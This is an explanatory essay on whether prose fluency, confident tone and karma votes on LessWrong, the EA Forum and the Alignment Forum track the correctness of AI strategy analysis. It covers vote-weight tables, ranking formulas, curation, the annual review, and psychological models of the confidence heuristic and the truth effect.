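# Prose quality, confident tone and forum votes as stand-ins for correct analysis of AI strategy

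## Why readers of AI strategy judge by style, confidence and votes

AI strategy analysis is writing that argues how artificial intelligence will develop and which actions would make the outcome better or worse. Researchers at AI companies and think tanks write it, as do grantmakers and many amateurs. Much of it appears on online forums without going through a journal. *Framing AI strategy*, a post on one of those forums, defines strategy as research "to inform interventions" and AI strategy as the search for interventions "to make AI go better".

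Readers usually cannot tell whether an analysis of AI strategy is correct when they read it, because the events it discusses have not happened yet. Some claims will remain unsettled even after those events. So readers judge the analysis by stand-ins they can see, commonly how well it is written, how confident its author sounds, and how many votes it has received. People who read and write about AI strategy disagree about how far to trust these stand-ins.

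### What anyone can check, and when

Suppose a writer discusses a law that would require outside experts to test every powerful AI model before its release. "At least one large country will pass such a law by the end of 2027" is a dated forecast. "The law would delay the most dangerous models by six months" is a causal claim about an intervention. "The delay would do more good than harm" is a judgment about whether the intervention helps.

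Only the forecast is sure to get outcome feedback, which is later information that shows whether a judgment was correct. At the end of 2027, anyone can check whether the law exists. To check the claim about delay, someone would have to know when the models would have come out without the law, which nobody can observe. Economists might compare countries with and without the law, but companies often release one model everywhere, and countries that pass such laws differ in other ways from those that do not. At best, readers will get a disputed estimate some years later.

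The judgment about good and harm is even harder to check. It depends on how long the delay is and what people do with the extra months. Safety researchers might use them well, or a less careful developer might catch up. It also depends on what counts as a better outcome, and people who agree on all the facts may disagree about that. If the writer's purpose was to prevent a catastrophe and none happens, that would fit equally well with the law having worked and with there having been no catastrophe to prevent.

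Feedback on dated forecasts sometimes comes within the year. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster checked ten predictions about what AI systems would be able to do by the end of 2026. The forecaster had given about an 80% chance to five of the tasks, such as matching an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or a similarly difficult video game, and about 20% to five harder ones. The forecaster did the check on August 13, with a lot of help from two AI models. A forecast can be settled early if AI has already done the task, but otherwise it stays open until December 31.

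The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its team grades in the following issue. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, the team counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial ones. The team says most year-ahead commentary on AI is never checked this way.

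Even a numerical forecast can take a while to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median survey forecasts with the scores AI models later reached. The forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against 40.7%), and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, they expected 60%. Epoch AI first reported a result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the measured error.

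These forecasts all concern what AI can do. That matters to strategy, but a person could get every forecast right and still give bad advice about the testing law. Readers, meanwhile, can vote on a post within minutes of its publication.

### LessWrong, the EA Forum and the Alignment Forum

Three connected websites carry a large share of this writing: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs the first two and wrote much of the code behind the third. LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, drew about 4.2 million visitors in 2025. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good. The EA Forum opened in 2014 and is supported by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity (EA Forum wiki, *Effective Altruism Forum*).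 It has a much smaller audience than LessWrong. Sarah, who ran the EA Forum until recently, reported 13,700 logged-in users over the year to September 2023 and estimated 20,000 to 30,000 users in all (*Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey*, 2024). She put the site's 2026 staff at a little over one and a half full-time posts (*Moving on from the EA Forum*, 2026).

The Alignment Forum is the most selective of the three. It opened in 2018 for research on how to make powerful AI systems act in line with human values, and its subjects range from technical models to the "strategic landscape". In a 2021 guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the site's team wrote that only 50 to 100 members could post without review, and that professional work on the subject was not enough to qualify. The team preferred a forum to a journal partly because it allowed "distributed rating of quality",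 or "peer review", and in that view readers' ratings do part of a referee's job.

Funders read these sites too. The membership in 2021 included staff of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Lightcone also wrote the software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, uses to run its selection process. The 2023 EA Forum survey asked users whether the site had led them to apply for a job or a grant, or to change where they donate. Vote totals can matter even if grantmakers don't look at them, because votes help decide which posts stay on the front page, where grantmakers and their applicants will see them.

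### Ease, confidence and calibration

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy it feels to take in information. Someone who reads instructions in small grey type on a crowded train may think them badly thought out, but find them sensible in clear black type at a kitchen table. Difficulty can come from an incoherent argument, but also from a poor typeface, an unfamiliar accent or a bad night's sleep. People notice the difficulty more readily than its source, so they may blame the argument for a problem caused by the typeface. Ease is still some evidence that an argument is sound, since coherent text is easier to follow, but a good stylist can make a weak argument easy to follow too.

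The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign that the speaker knows the answer. Suppose a visitor asks two passers-by the way to the station, and one says "second left" while the other thinks it might be left somewhere. Most visitors would follow the first, and they would usually be right to if people who know the way tend to sound surer than people who do not. The heuristic fails when a passer-by sounds sure about everything.

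Readers would like to know a writer's calibration, which is how closely the writer's stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A handful of predictions is too few to judge this. *Hurtling through 2026* makes five predictions at about 80%. If they are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer right about 26% of the time, and someone tossing a coin for each would get four or more right about 19% of the time. A long record without probabilities is not much more help. The State of AI Report's 48% hit rate would suggest good calibration if the team had given each prediction even odds, but poor calibration if it had been 90% sure of each.

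Writers on AI strategy may wait years to find out whether they were right, whereas weather forecasters find out every day. A reader new to a writer on AI strategy therefore has no track record to check and can judge only by tone.

### What a vote can express

Unlike prose quality and confident tone, forum votes come from other readers. On all three sites, the votes on a post add up to its karma score. Readers may vote for a post because they think it is true, because they think it is useful, or just because they enjoyed reading it, and the score does not show which.

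A post about AI strategy is often true, useful or engaging without being all three. A true post may tell its readers nothing new, and a mistaken one can be useful if it prompts somebody to publish the correction. Very few people may enjoy a careful technical report, even if it is true and useful. An account of a quarrel between two organisations may hold readers' attention without helping them decide anything.

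The EA Forum team's official *Guide to norms on the Forum* describes a vote as a signal of what would be useful for others to read in order to do more good. The accompanying suggestions, which came up in a debate that a user named Henry started about voting power, are looser and include "You just generally like it" as a reason to upvote. They explicitly rule out agreement with an opinion as a reason for a strong vote, which carries extra weight. Factual errors and bad reasoning are listed as reasons to downvote, but no reason to upvote mentions accuracy directly. The closest is that the reader "learned something important". A voter who doesn't notice an error can therefore follow the guidance and still upvote a post that is wrong.

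Voters seem to disagree about what karma is for, judging by the discussion of *Forum karma overrates some posts*, an EA Forum post about the high scores of posts on community affairs. One participant was content for karma to reflect popularity and accessibility, because high scores then pick out posts that a general reader will get something from. The same person thought that most readers lack the expertise to judge a specialised post, and that a post can be interesting, accessible "and also wrong". A member of the Forum's staff wanted karma to point people to whatever would be most useful for them to read. Another reader admitted to reading mostly community posts, because they take less energy, but saving almost all upvotes for technical ones, perhaps because those are what the reader aspires to read. In the free-text answers to the 2023 survey, Sarah found that many respondents treat the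 Forum as entertainment.

### The case against the stand-ins and the case for them

Critics think judging analysis by style, confidence and votes rewards persuasive writing. A fluent, confident writer wins readers over, those readers vote for the post, and later readers see its score and are persuaded before they start reading. One experienced alignment researcher has warned that a high karma score does not guarantee sound reasoning.

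Henry worries about groupthink, because people with popular views collect more karma, and karma gives them heavier votes that they can use to promote the same views. On LessWrong, a strong vote counts for 1 to 16 points, according to a table by jimrandomh and others. Bob Jacobs, a critic in the same debate, added that norms against voting for one's own side can't be enforced because votes are private, and that any poll about the system misses the people who disliked it and left. In the experience of Sarah, who has worked inside the organisation, drama drives more engagement on the EA Forum than anything else and brings the worst comment sections. Sarah no longer trusts the community to correct itself.

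A post may collect votes because its prose is seductive, because its conclusion is popular, or because it is about a fight. Any of these would make votes a less reliable sign that the post is correct, but plainer writing would help only with the first.

Defenders of these stand-ins argue that a person who does not understand a subject has trouble explaining it in a sensible order, and that clear prose makes mistakes easier for others to find. On votes, the defenders in Henry's debate argued that people earn karma by contributing, so those with a lot of it tend to be good judges of what belongs on the site. They also reported that well-reasoned posts with unpopular conclusions still do well. A participant in the discussion of *Forum karma overrates some posts* argued more cautiously that many good posts get little karma, perhaps because they are too technical or never find readers, but that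 bad posts seldom rise to the top.

Readers also rely on votes because there are too many posts for anyone to check. LessWrong published about 750 in one month of late 2025, or about 25 a day. A reader who ignored votes would have to choose posts by some other sign, such as the title or the author's fame, which may be no better.

The defenders' evidence is weaker than their argument. One of them noted that when the community votes a post below zero, the verdict usually seems right. But this defender is a regular member of the community and could share its taste in posts and its mistakes.

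### What would tell the two positions apart

Both camps can accept that well-written posts get more votes. They disagree about what happens when a post has good style without good analysis, or the reverse.

Researchers can test whether style affects readers' judgment by keeping a text's content fixed, changing only the typeface, the tone or the visible score, and asking readers how accurate the text is. If the ratings change, style is affecting judgment on its own. Someone who defends judging by style could accept this result and still argue that, outside the laboratory, the better-written text might be the more accurate one most of the time.

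To find out whether style, confidence and votes track correctness, someone has to take real texts, score their claims once the outcomes are known, and compare those scores with how the texts read and how many votes they had. The sample must include low-karma posts as well as high-karma ones to test the claim that some good posts get little karma but bad ones seldom get much. Rían O'M, who defended weighted votes in Henry's debate, proposed a simpler check on groupthink, which is to see whether the most upvoted posts match the views of the users with the most karma. That would show whose opinions get upvoted, though not whether they are correct. Because readers need some filter, these signs should also be compared with the alternatives, since a weak sign may be worth using if every other sign is weaker.

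When a question is never resolved, researchers can ask whether readers still value a post a year or more after voting on it. This is weaker evidence, because the later judges often belong to the same community and can see the old score. It may be the only evidence available for causal claims and for judgments of help or harm.

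## How votes are counted on LessWrong, the EA Forum and the Alignment Forum

A karma score on any of the three sites is a weighted sum of votes, so it does not show how many readers liked a post. Some users' votes count for more than others', and every user can cast either a normal or a strong vote.

### The weight table

To cast a normal vote, a reader clicks once on the up or down button beside a post or comment. Holding the button down, or tapping it twice on a phone, makes the vote strong. The size of either vote depends on the voter's own karma, which is the sum of the scores on everything the voter has posted. jimrandomh's table has sixteen steps for strong votes and only two for normal ones. These are some of them:

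| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same numbers, and LessWrong's explanation of them also appears on the Alignment Forum. Some older descriptions mention normal votes worth 3 points, but LessWrong capped them at 2 in February 2020. The rules could differ in future because LessWrong and the EA Forum, which ran on the same code until recently, are developing separately. LessWrong converted its copy in 2025, and the EA Forum's developers announced in *EA Forum Update* in June 2026 that they were writing a new codebase.

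A strong upvote from a user with 10,000 karma adds 9 points to a post, so five such users add 45 points, as much as 45 newcomers could add with one vote each. Regular upvotes from the same five users would add only 10. On LessWrong, readers can hover over the score to see how many votes produced it. A new EA Forum post carries its author's own strong upvote by default, so it opens at 9 if the author has 10,000 karma and at 1 if the author is new.

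Extra voting power takes much more karma at higher levels. A user's strong vote rises from 1 point to 6 over the first 1,000 karma, gains three more points over the next 9,000, and gains the last seven over another 490,000. In the discussion of the EA Forum post *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one commenter was alarmed to learn that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. Another participant had pointed out that nobody on the EA Forum then had 25,000 karma, so in practice the ratio was at most 9 to 1. On LessWrong, the votes of the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had reached 13 points when users checked.

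Karma also gives authors some control over who can reply to them. A LessWrong author with 2,000 karma may delete comments on their own front-page posts and ban individual users from commenting there. The threshold is 50 for posts kept off the front page. The site also automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can post.

### How a post reaches the front page and stays there

LessWrong's moderators look at every new post before votes have much effect on it and classify it as either a Frontpage post or a personal blogpost. The list on the home page shows only Frontpage posts unless a reader changes the setting. A Frontpage post must be relevant to the site's main interests, not be tied to recent events, and try to explain rather than persuade. Moderators apply the rule against persuasion to the author's manner and don't check whether the conclusion is right.

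After that, a post's place depends on its karma and its age. LessWrong uses the ranking formula of Hacker News, a technology news site. In its simple form it is

ranking score = (P − 1) / (T + 2)^G

where P is the post's points, T is its age in hours and G is a constant called gravity, which Hacker News sets at 1.8 by default. Subtracting one point removes the author's own vote. The larger G is, the faster old posts sink.

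Suppose two posts by newcomers are both an hour old. Five other newcomers have upvoted one, and the five users with 10,000 karma have strongly upvoted the other. The numerators are 5 and 45. With Hacker News's default gravity, the ranking scores are about 0.7 and 6.2, and the second post will be roughly eight hours old before its score falls to 0.7. In that time more people see it and can vote for it, even though the same number of early readers liked each post.

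The EA Forum also ranks posts by karma and age, but its staff adjust the ranking by topic. A reader who follows a topic sees posts on it ranked as though they had 25 extra points. Under rules the staff published in 2022, visitors who had not logged in saw posts about the effective altruism community ranked as though they had half their karma. The site later gave these posts their own section. The staff thought they collected too much karma because everybody can have an opinion on them. Two staff members found that the ten highest-karma posts of 2022 were all about the community, although such posts received less than a third of that year's karma.

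Posts can also reach the top through curation, which means people choose them by hand. LessWrong's moderators pick about three posts a week that they consider "especially well-written, insightful, instructive, or otherwise important". The site emails these to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and usually more than half of them open the message. Good writing is therefore an official reason to promote a post, while accuracy counts only as part of being "insightful" or "otherwise important". On the EA Forum, a curated post returns to the top of the front page with a star beside it. Staff use curation partly to make up for bad luck with karma, for example when a valuable post came out at an unfortunate time or had a boring title.

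### The Alignment Forum's separate karma

Every post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where it shows two scores, ordinary LessWrong karma and Alignment Forum karma (marked with the Greek letter omega). Any LessWrong user's vote changes the ordinary score, but only votes from people with voting rights on the Alignment Forum also change the Alignment Forum score.

This lets readers compare the opinion of a selected group with that of the crowd, which the EA Forum does not offer. If a post about AI strategy has 200 points on LessWrong and very few omega points, the specialists may have been less impressed than everyone else, or may not have voted. Their score is not an independent check, because they can see the general score when they vote and their own votes are part of it. The site's team also selected them for their research on alignment, and someone may be very good at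 that without being good at predicting what governments and companies will do.

### What voters are told, and agreement votes

LessWrong asks users to upvote when they mean "I want to see more of this" and to downvote when they want to see less. It also asks them to judge each post separately and not to punish an author by downvoting everything they have written. Users can lose their accounts for mass voting or voting from fake accounts. The EA Forum used to label its vote buttons with the question "How much do you like this overall?". Sarah reported in *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025) that the team had changed this to "Is this a valuable contribution?". Under the new wording, voters are meant to consider other readers as well as their own enjoyment, but neither site asks them whether a post is correct.

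Voters used to express agreement or disagreement through karma because they had no other button for it. If a comment had a low score, its author could not tell whether readers thought it was wrong or thought it didn't belong on the site. In June 2022 LessWrong added a second vote to comments, which records only whether the voter agrees. The EA Forum followed that September. Agreement votes don't change a comment's karma, its author's karma or the order in which comments appear, so a reader can upvote a comment for adding something and still mark it as wrong.

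An EA Forum user objected that the two votes would hardly ever differ, and could not imagine strongly disagreeing with something while wanting more people to see it. Another user replied that this comment was a good example, since it argued sensibly for a view the second user did not hold. The first user answered that the two votes would still usually match, and at least one person on LessWrong offered to bet on that.

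Other critics accepted the aim but disliked the design. One LessWrong user wanted buttons for "true" and "false", because people might click "agree" for whatever side they support. Someone else worried that people would click "disagree" instead of writing down their reasons. Another objection was that agreement should still affect the ranking in threads that ask a factual question, where readers want the right answer at the top and agreement might help put it there. A defender of the change replied that a comment section is closer to an echo chamber if it ranks the audience's existing beliefs highest than if it ranks good arguments highest, including those for conclusions most people reject.

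Posts do not have agreement votes, although users of both sites have asked for them. Most AI strategy analysis therefore has no agreement score, because people usually publish it as posts. A useful score for posts would be hard to design. A long post about the testing law might predict that the law will pass, estimate the delay it would cause and conclude that governments should adopt it, and a single score could not show which of these claims readers accepted. Comments have the same problem. Soon after LessWrong introduced agreement votes, one user tried to get around it by posting each claim in a comment as a separate reply, so that people could vote on the claims separately.

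Authors can open a post with an "epistemic status", a short note on how sure they are and how much work went into the post. One critic of the EA Forum's karma system described their own post as "grumpy, not committed". With such a note, readers don't have to infer an author's confidence from the tone, because even a forcefully written post can be marked as speculation. But the note is optional, and it is less informative when authors are poor judges of how sure they should be.

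### Should karma buy voting power?

When LessWrong introduced strong votes in 2018, one of its developers wrote that the team did not want to count how many people liked a post, because authors who aim for that number end up producing clickbait, tribal posts or posts too bland to object to. The team wanted to reward what thoughtful people consider really good, so it gave more weight to votes from users who had already earned karma, as a way of identifying such people.

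Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, has defended the weights by arguing that they keep voting stable. On most of the internet, he argued, a popular thread attracts many newcomers, whose votes outnumber those of the regulars. The most upvoted posts in many sections of Reddit have little to do with the section's subject, because they reached Reddit's front page. This matters for AI strategy because posts about famous companies or alarming forecasts tend to attract outsiders. Habryka called weighted voting messy, but thought it had helped LessWrong more than anything else he had worked on there.

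Henry raised the groupthink objection in April 2025 in *Poll*, which asked EA Forum users whether vote power should scale with karma. More than sixty users answered on a sliding scale from disagree to agree. One participant imagined two factions, of 67 and 33 people, who vote only for their own faction. The larger faction starts with about twice the karma. If voting power were proportional to karma, each of its members would soon have a vote worth twice as much, so its comments would get four times as much karma as the other faction's, then eight times, and so on.

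The same participant noted that the real weights are not proportional, and the table shows how much difference this makes. If members of the larger faction have 10,000 karma each, those of the smaller one have 5,000, and everybody uses strong votes, the totals are 67 × 9 = 603 points against 33 × 8 = 264. The ratio between the two sides rises from 2.0 to 2.3, and after that it barely grows, because doubling one's karma adds only about one point to a strong vote. The weights therefore amplify a majority, but most of its advantage comes from having more members and would remain if every vote were equal. The participant proposed basing voting power on the number of different people who have upvoted a user, which would stop the loop altogether.

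Toby Tremlett, who manages the Forum's content, argued in *Poll* that weighted votes help make moderation sustainable. An opponent answered that volunteers moderate a Reddit section about spreadsheets that is about three times as busy. Somebody else replied that spreadsheet users do not have to get through a scandal like the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism. Another supporter compared the system to a market, in which influence goes to people with a good track record. The comparison is weak on the point that matters most here, because forum users gain influence by writing things that other users like, while traders gain it by being right about prices.

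Several participants worried more about how people use strong votes than about how large the votes are. If a comment gets three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 points and nine normal upvotes worth 2 each, it ends at −6 even though three quarters of its voters upvoted it. One suggestion was to count at most a third of the votes on each side as strong when determining whether to hide something. The downvotes would then total 13 points, and the comment would stay visible at +5.

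LessWrong has relied on good faith and the small nuisance of holding down a button to limit strong votes. A critic in 2018 thought this would reward the least scrupulous users, who could use strong votes all the time and gain more influence than those who used them sparingly. Some of the users with the most powerful votes do seem to hold back. One with a 10-point vote rarely used it on comments because it felt so large, and another disliked that a sudden jump in a score can reveal who voted. If users with the most powerful votes use them less readily than others do, the published table overstates their influence, and nobody outside the site's staff can tell by how much.

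### Should readers see the score first?

On LessWrong, a comment's score and agreement total appear above its text. One user argued that this is a poor design for a site devoted to truth-seeking, because readers learn what others think before forming their own opinion. They proposed moving both numbers to the bottom, or hiding them for the first hour so that one early strong vote could not lead others to vote the same way.

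A member of the LessWrong team answered that people have to choose what to read before they read it. The team member reads perhaps a tenth of what they scroll past, and a comment's score, whether 2 or 35, makes a great difference to that choice. Hiding early scores would also prevent the team member from rescuing harmless comments that have drawn an early downvote, which they often do. A post that falls to −5 disappears from most readers' view, so it may not recover from early downvoting. In reply, the critic suggested requiring at least two downvotes before the software hides anything.

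The critic was partly persuaded, and came to favour keeping karma at the top of a comment and moving only the agreement score to the bottom. Readers need to know in advance whether a comment is worth their time, but not whether other people believe it. This change could not help posts, which have only a karma score.

In 2013 the writer gwern ran a small experiment on LessWrong to test whether an early vote and comment influence later votes. He followed the posts of eight authors, gave each new post an upvote or a downvote at random, and added a comment with a stock reason such as "not enough math". A month later, the two groups' scores differed by about 10 points on average after gwern adjusted for one hugely popular post, and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few posts, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. It is therefore evidence against the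 idea that most voters simply follow the first vote, but a moderate effect remains quite possible. It also tested only a single early vote and comment, while a reader today may open a post that already has 80 points.

### Voting toward a total

Because the score is visible, users can also vote to move a post's karma toward the total they think it deserves, and some do. One user described giving a strong downvote to a post they would have upvoted if its score had been lower.

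Defenders of the practice give the example of a hundred people with identical tastes who read two comments, one good and one great. If each person upvotes whatever they like, both comments end up at 100. If they stop upvoting the good one when it reaches about 33, readers can see from the scores that the great one is three times as good. The defenders also argue that without this restraint, a score mostly measures how many people saw a comment, and a slightly bad comment could sink to −80, which would be cruel to its author.

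Opponents of voting toward a target score say that readers have different standards. Some upvote only excellent comments and others upvote anything useful, so better comments would get higher scores even if nobody looked at the total. Opponents also think votes are easier to interpret when people ignore the total. If ten people vote this way and produce a score of 25, the author learns that their average opinion was worth 2.5 points. When people vote toward a target, the last few may have been correcting the earlier votes.

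Voting toward a total is a problem for anyone who uses karma as evidence that an analysis is correct. A hundred people who each judge an argument separately provide far more information than ten who judge it and ninety who adjust the result. A score of 60 may mean that most recent voters thought 60 was about right for a post of that kind, and some of them may have based that figure on the score they saw. One of the defenders suggested avoiding this by hiding a comment's karma until the reader has voted, then showing something closer to an average than a sum.

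### Choosing posts by hand in 2026

In January 2026 the EA Forum staff asked users for requests in *What do you want to see from the Forum team this year?* A user called ParetoPrinciple replied that they had not liked going by karma in 2025 and wanted more lists of recommended posts, chosen by individuals with some kind of track record.

The staff later tried a new home page of "featured" posts, which moderators choose because they could change how someone gives money or plans a career. A featured post has to be engaging, clear and honest, without exaggeration or overly emotional language. The staff expected to pick about six posts a week. In case they overlooked good posts, they also included nearly every post with more than 100 karma, except community news, announcements and similar posts, and expected this to add about two more a week. One user objected that this would draw even more readers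 to popular posts and away from valuable unpopular ones. Another pointed out that posts might find it harder to reach 100 karma once they no longer appeared on the default page. The moderators' judgment is also a stand-in for correctness, since they have to judge most arguments before anyone knows how they turned out, so the page mostly combines two stand-ins rather than replacing one with a better one.

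### The annual review

In LessWrong's annual review, held each winter, users look again at posts that are about one to two years old, so that initial excitement has had time to fade and mistakes have had time to surface. LessWrong compares the process to peer review. The review of posts from 2024 opened on December 1, 2025, and the results came out on February 7, 2026.

LessWrong's annual review has three stages. For two weeks users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes, and a post needs two to advance. Over the next four weeks users review and debate the posts, and any post without a written review drops out, however popular it is. The final vote takes another two weeks. Some reviews are full posts. In January 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, published a six-minute post reassessing *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which argues that one AI project could gain a decisive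 lead over all others even if progress is gradual.

The final stage uses quadratic voting. In the general method, each voter has a fixed number of points, and giving a post n votes uses n² of them. A voter with 100 points could give ten votes to one post, five to each of four posts, or one to each of 100.

The number of points used on a post is the square of the number of votes it gets from a voter, a rule meant to make people reveal how strongly they feel. If every vote took one point, a voter who wanted the most influence would spend the whole budget on a single favourite. Under the quadratic rule, the nth vote for a post takes 2n − 1 points, so the tenth takes 19 while the first vote for another post takes only 1. Someone who cares three times as much about one post as another gets the most from the budget by giving it three times as many votes, for instance nine and three, which use 90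 points in all. Strong votes on ordinary karma don't use up a budget, so only a reader's own restraint stops them from giving one to every post.

LessWrong has also experimented with prediction markets on whether a post will do well in the review. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if some event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Readers can therefore see a forecast of the community's later verdict while a post is still new, made by people who lose if they are wrong. The traders are still forecasting an opinion, so a good trader bets on the verdict they expect reviewers to reach about an AI strategy post, even if that verdict is wrong.

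During the review of 2019's posts, one user set up polls on 26 claims and asked readers how probable they thought each one was. Of these devices, the polls deal most directly with whether an analysis is true, and if events later settle a claim, someone could score the answers.

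## Theoretical arguments on when style and confidence indicate truth

If readers vote for a post because it sounds confident or reads easily, its karma is a good guide to truth only when confidence and readability are good guides too. Psychologists, game theorists and an essayist have each argued that they can be, under certain conditions. Most of these arguments are about restaurants, trivia or essays in general, so it isn't obvious whether the conditions hold for AI strategy.

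### Why it can pay to follow the surer person

In 1995 Thomas and McFadyen published a mathematical model of the confidence heuristic. As Pulford, Colman and colleagues explain in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018), the model covers people who want the same outcome but know different amounts about how to get it. Their example is two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between a Thai restaurant and a pasta restaurant. Ava has heard that the Thai one is much better, and Ben knows nothing about either. Both would enjoy the Thai meal more, but the worst outcome for both is failing to agree and not eating together.

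Thomas and McFadyen assumed that speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of their evidence, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive than hesitant ones. Under these assumptions, Ava will sound surer than Ben, and Ben will go along with her even if she never mentions her sister. They proved that, in situations like this, these habits reliably lead people to the best joint decision.

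A made-up example shows why deferring works. Suppose Ava's evidence identifies the better restaurant 90% of the time and Ben's does so 60% of the time. Each friend gets 2 points if they eat together at the better restaurant, 1 if they eat together at the worse one, and 0 if they go to different places. If both follow Ava, each can expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 points. If both follow Ben, each can expect 1.6. If each follows their own evidence and their errors are independent, each can expect only 1.12.

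They would do no better by pooling their evidence. When they disagree, Ava's evidence favours her restaurant by 9 to 1 and Ben's favours his by 3 to 2, so the combined evidence favours Ava's by 6 to 1. With two people and two equally plausible options, the pooled evidence always favours the surer person's choice.

In a larger group, the most confident person's answer isn't always the best one to follow. Suppose one person is 90% sure of one option, and three others with separate evidence are each 70% sure of the other. The three have combined odds of about 12.7 to 1, which outweigh the first person's 9 to 1, so the group should go with the three. Someone who reads several writers on AI strategy and follows the most confident one can therefore go wrong even if every writer is honest and well calibrated.

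### Whether writers on AI strategy fit the model

Ava would spoil her own evening if she misled Ben. Pulford and colleagues contrast her with a used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for five more years. The dealer may well know more than the customer, but the customer has little reason to trust the dealer's confidence because their interests conflict.

Writers on AI strategy are somewhere between Ava and the dealer. They would suffer from an AI catastrophe like everyone else, so they have a real interest in getting the answer right. But an author who wants readers gains from a widely shared post whether or not it is correct, and a grant applicant gains if the funder thinks the applicant's problem is urgent. The author gets the attention or money but shares the harm from bad advice with everyone else. Even a well-meaning author therefore has some reason to sound surer than the evidence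 allows.

People adjust how confident they appear when they benefit from it. In an experiment by Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), men overstated their confidence in their IQ test scores when this could scare off a competitor, and both sexes understated it when they could gain by luring one in. In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, players could gain from a partner's mistake, and the better-informed player signalled deceptively in roughly a third of trials, mostly by feigning doubt and letting the partner suggest an answer first. Authors usually want readers to agree, so they are tempted to overstate their confidence.

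The model also requires that one person knows more than the other. Someone who has worked at an AI company may know how it makes decisions, so their confidence about that gives an outsider some evidence. But perhaps nobody has strong evidence on whether a six-month delay to the most dangerous models would do more good than harm. If so, some writers will sound surer than others mainly because of their temperament. Pulford and colleagues found a hint of this in one experiment, where people with dominant, less open personalities were more persuasive than others when their evidence was weak.

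Thomas and McFadyen thought the heuristic applied particularly when people cannot pass on their evidence directly. A written analysis can usually include the evidence, so readers have less need to infer it from the tone. Ava, for example, could give her reason in a sentence. If an author is certain about the effects of a law but gives no reasons, readers should wonder why they are missing. Readers may learn more from tone when a judgment is hard to put into words, such as an experienced official's sense of how a government will react.

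The assumption that confidence matches evidence is the hardest one to defend for online writing. Thomas and McFadyen described it as a social norm, and the heuristic fails unless most people follow that norm. The programmer and blogger Dan Luu has the impression that confident, unqualified statements help writers become popular, much as they help people get promoted at work. If Luu is right, the norm can break down without anyone exaggerating on purpose, because naturally overconfident writers will attract the largest audiences. The writers people read most often will then be less well calibrated than writers in general.

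Concern for reputation could discourage unwarranted confidence. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, start from the observation that overconfidence typically damages a speaker's reputation. But listeners first have to find out that the speaker was overconfident, and Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found that people rely on confidence when feedback is unavailable or costly. An author therefore risks very little by sounding sure that a law will do more harm than good, because that claim is much harder to check than a forecast for a specific date.

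### Whether ease is a good reason to believe something

Schwarz (2023) argues that people draw on processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, when they judge both beauty and truth, even if the ease comes from something irrelevant. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that relying on fluency to judge truth is usually sensible. They follow the philosopher Alvin Goldman in holding that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, and they count a process as reliable if it gives the right answer more than half the time.

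Their analysis focuses on ease that comes from repetition. People tend to rate a statement as truer after meeting it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, drew on 182 studies of it. Reber and Unkelbach apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for working out how probable something is in the light of new evidence:

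P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

P(true | easy) is the probability that a statement is true given that it feels easy. Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has already encountered, and assume that encountering a statement makes it feel equally easy whether it is true or false. P(easy | true) and P(easy | false) are then equal, so P(true | easy) = P(true). If most of the statements someone has encountered are true, most of those that feel easy are also true.

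They give several reasons to expect this. Speakers mostly say what they believe. Only one figure for the height of the Cheops pyramid is correct, and a huge number are wrong, so people should come across the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. True statements must also be consistent with each other, and people find coherent material easier to process.

In their worked example, someone has encountered 100 statements, 90 of them true, and judges 60% of the 100 to be true because they feel easy to process. Unkelbach found roughly that percentage in an experiment. The person accepts 54 of the 90 true statements and rejects 4 of the 10 false ones, so 58 of the 100 judgments are right. If all 100 statements had been false, only 40 judgments would have been right.

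This defence of ease is rather weak. On these assumptions, people cannot use ease to tell a familiar truth from a familiar falsehood, and their judgments beat chance only because nearly all the statements in the example are true. Someone who accepted all 100 would have been right 90 times.

The result also depends on which statements are in the pool. One of the paper's reviewers imagined a pool of all possible statements in which only one in 1,000 is true, and supposed that a third of the true statements and one in 1,000 of the false ones feel easy. Ease is then very informative, because it raises the chance that a statement is true from 0.1% to about 25%, but most easy statements are still false.

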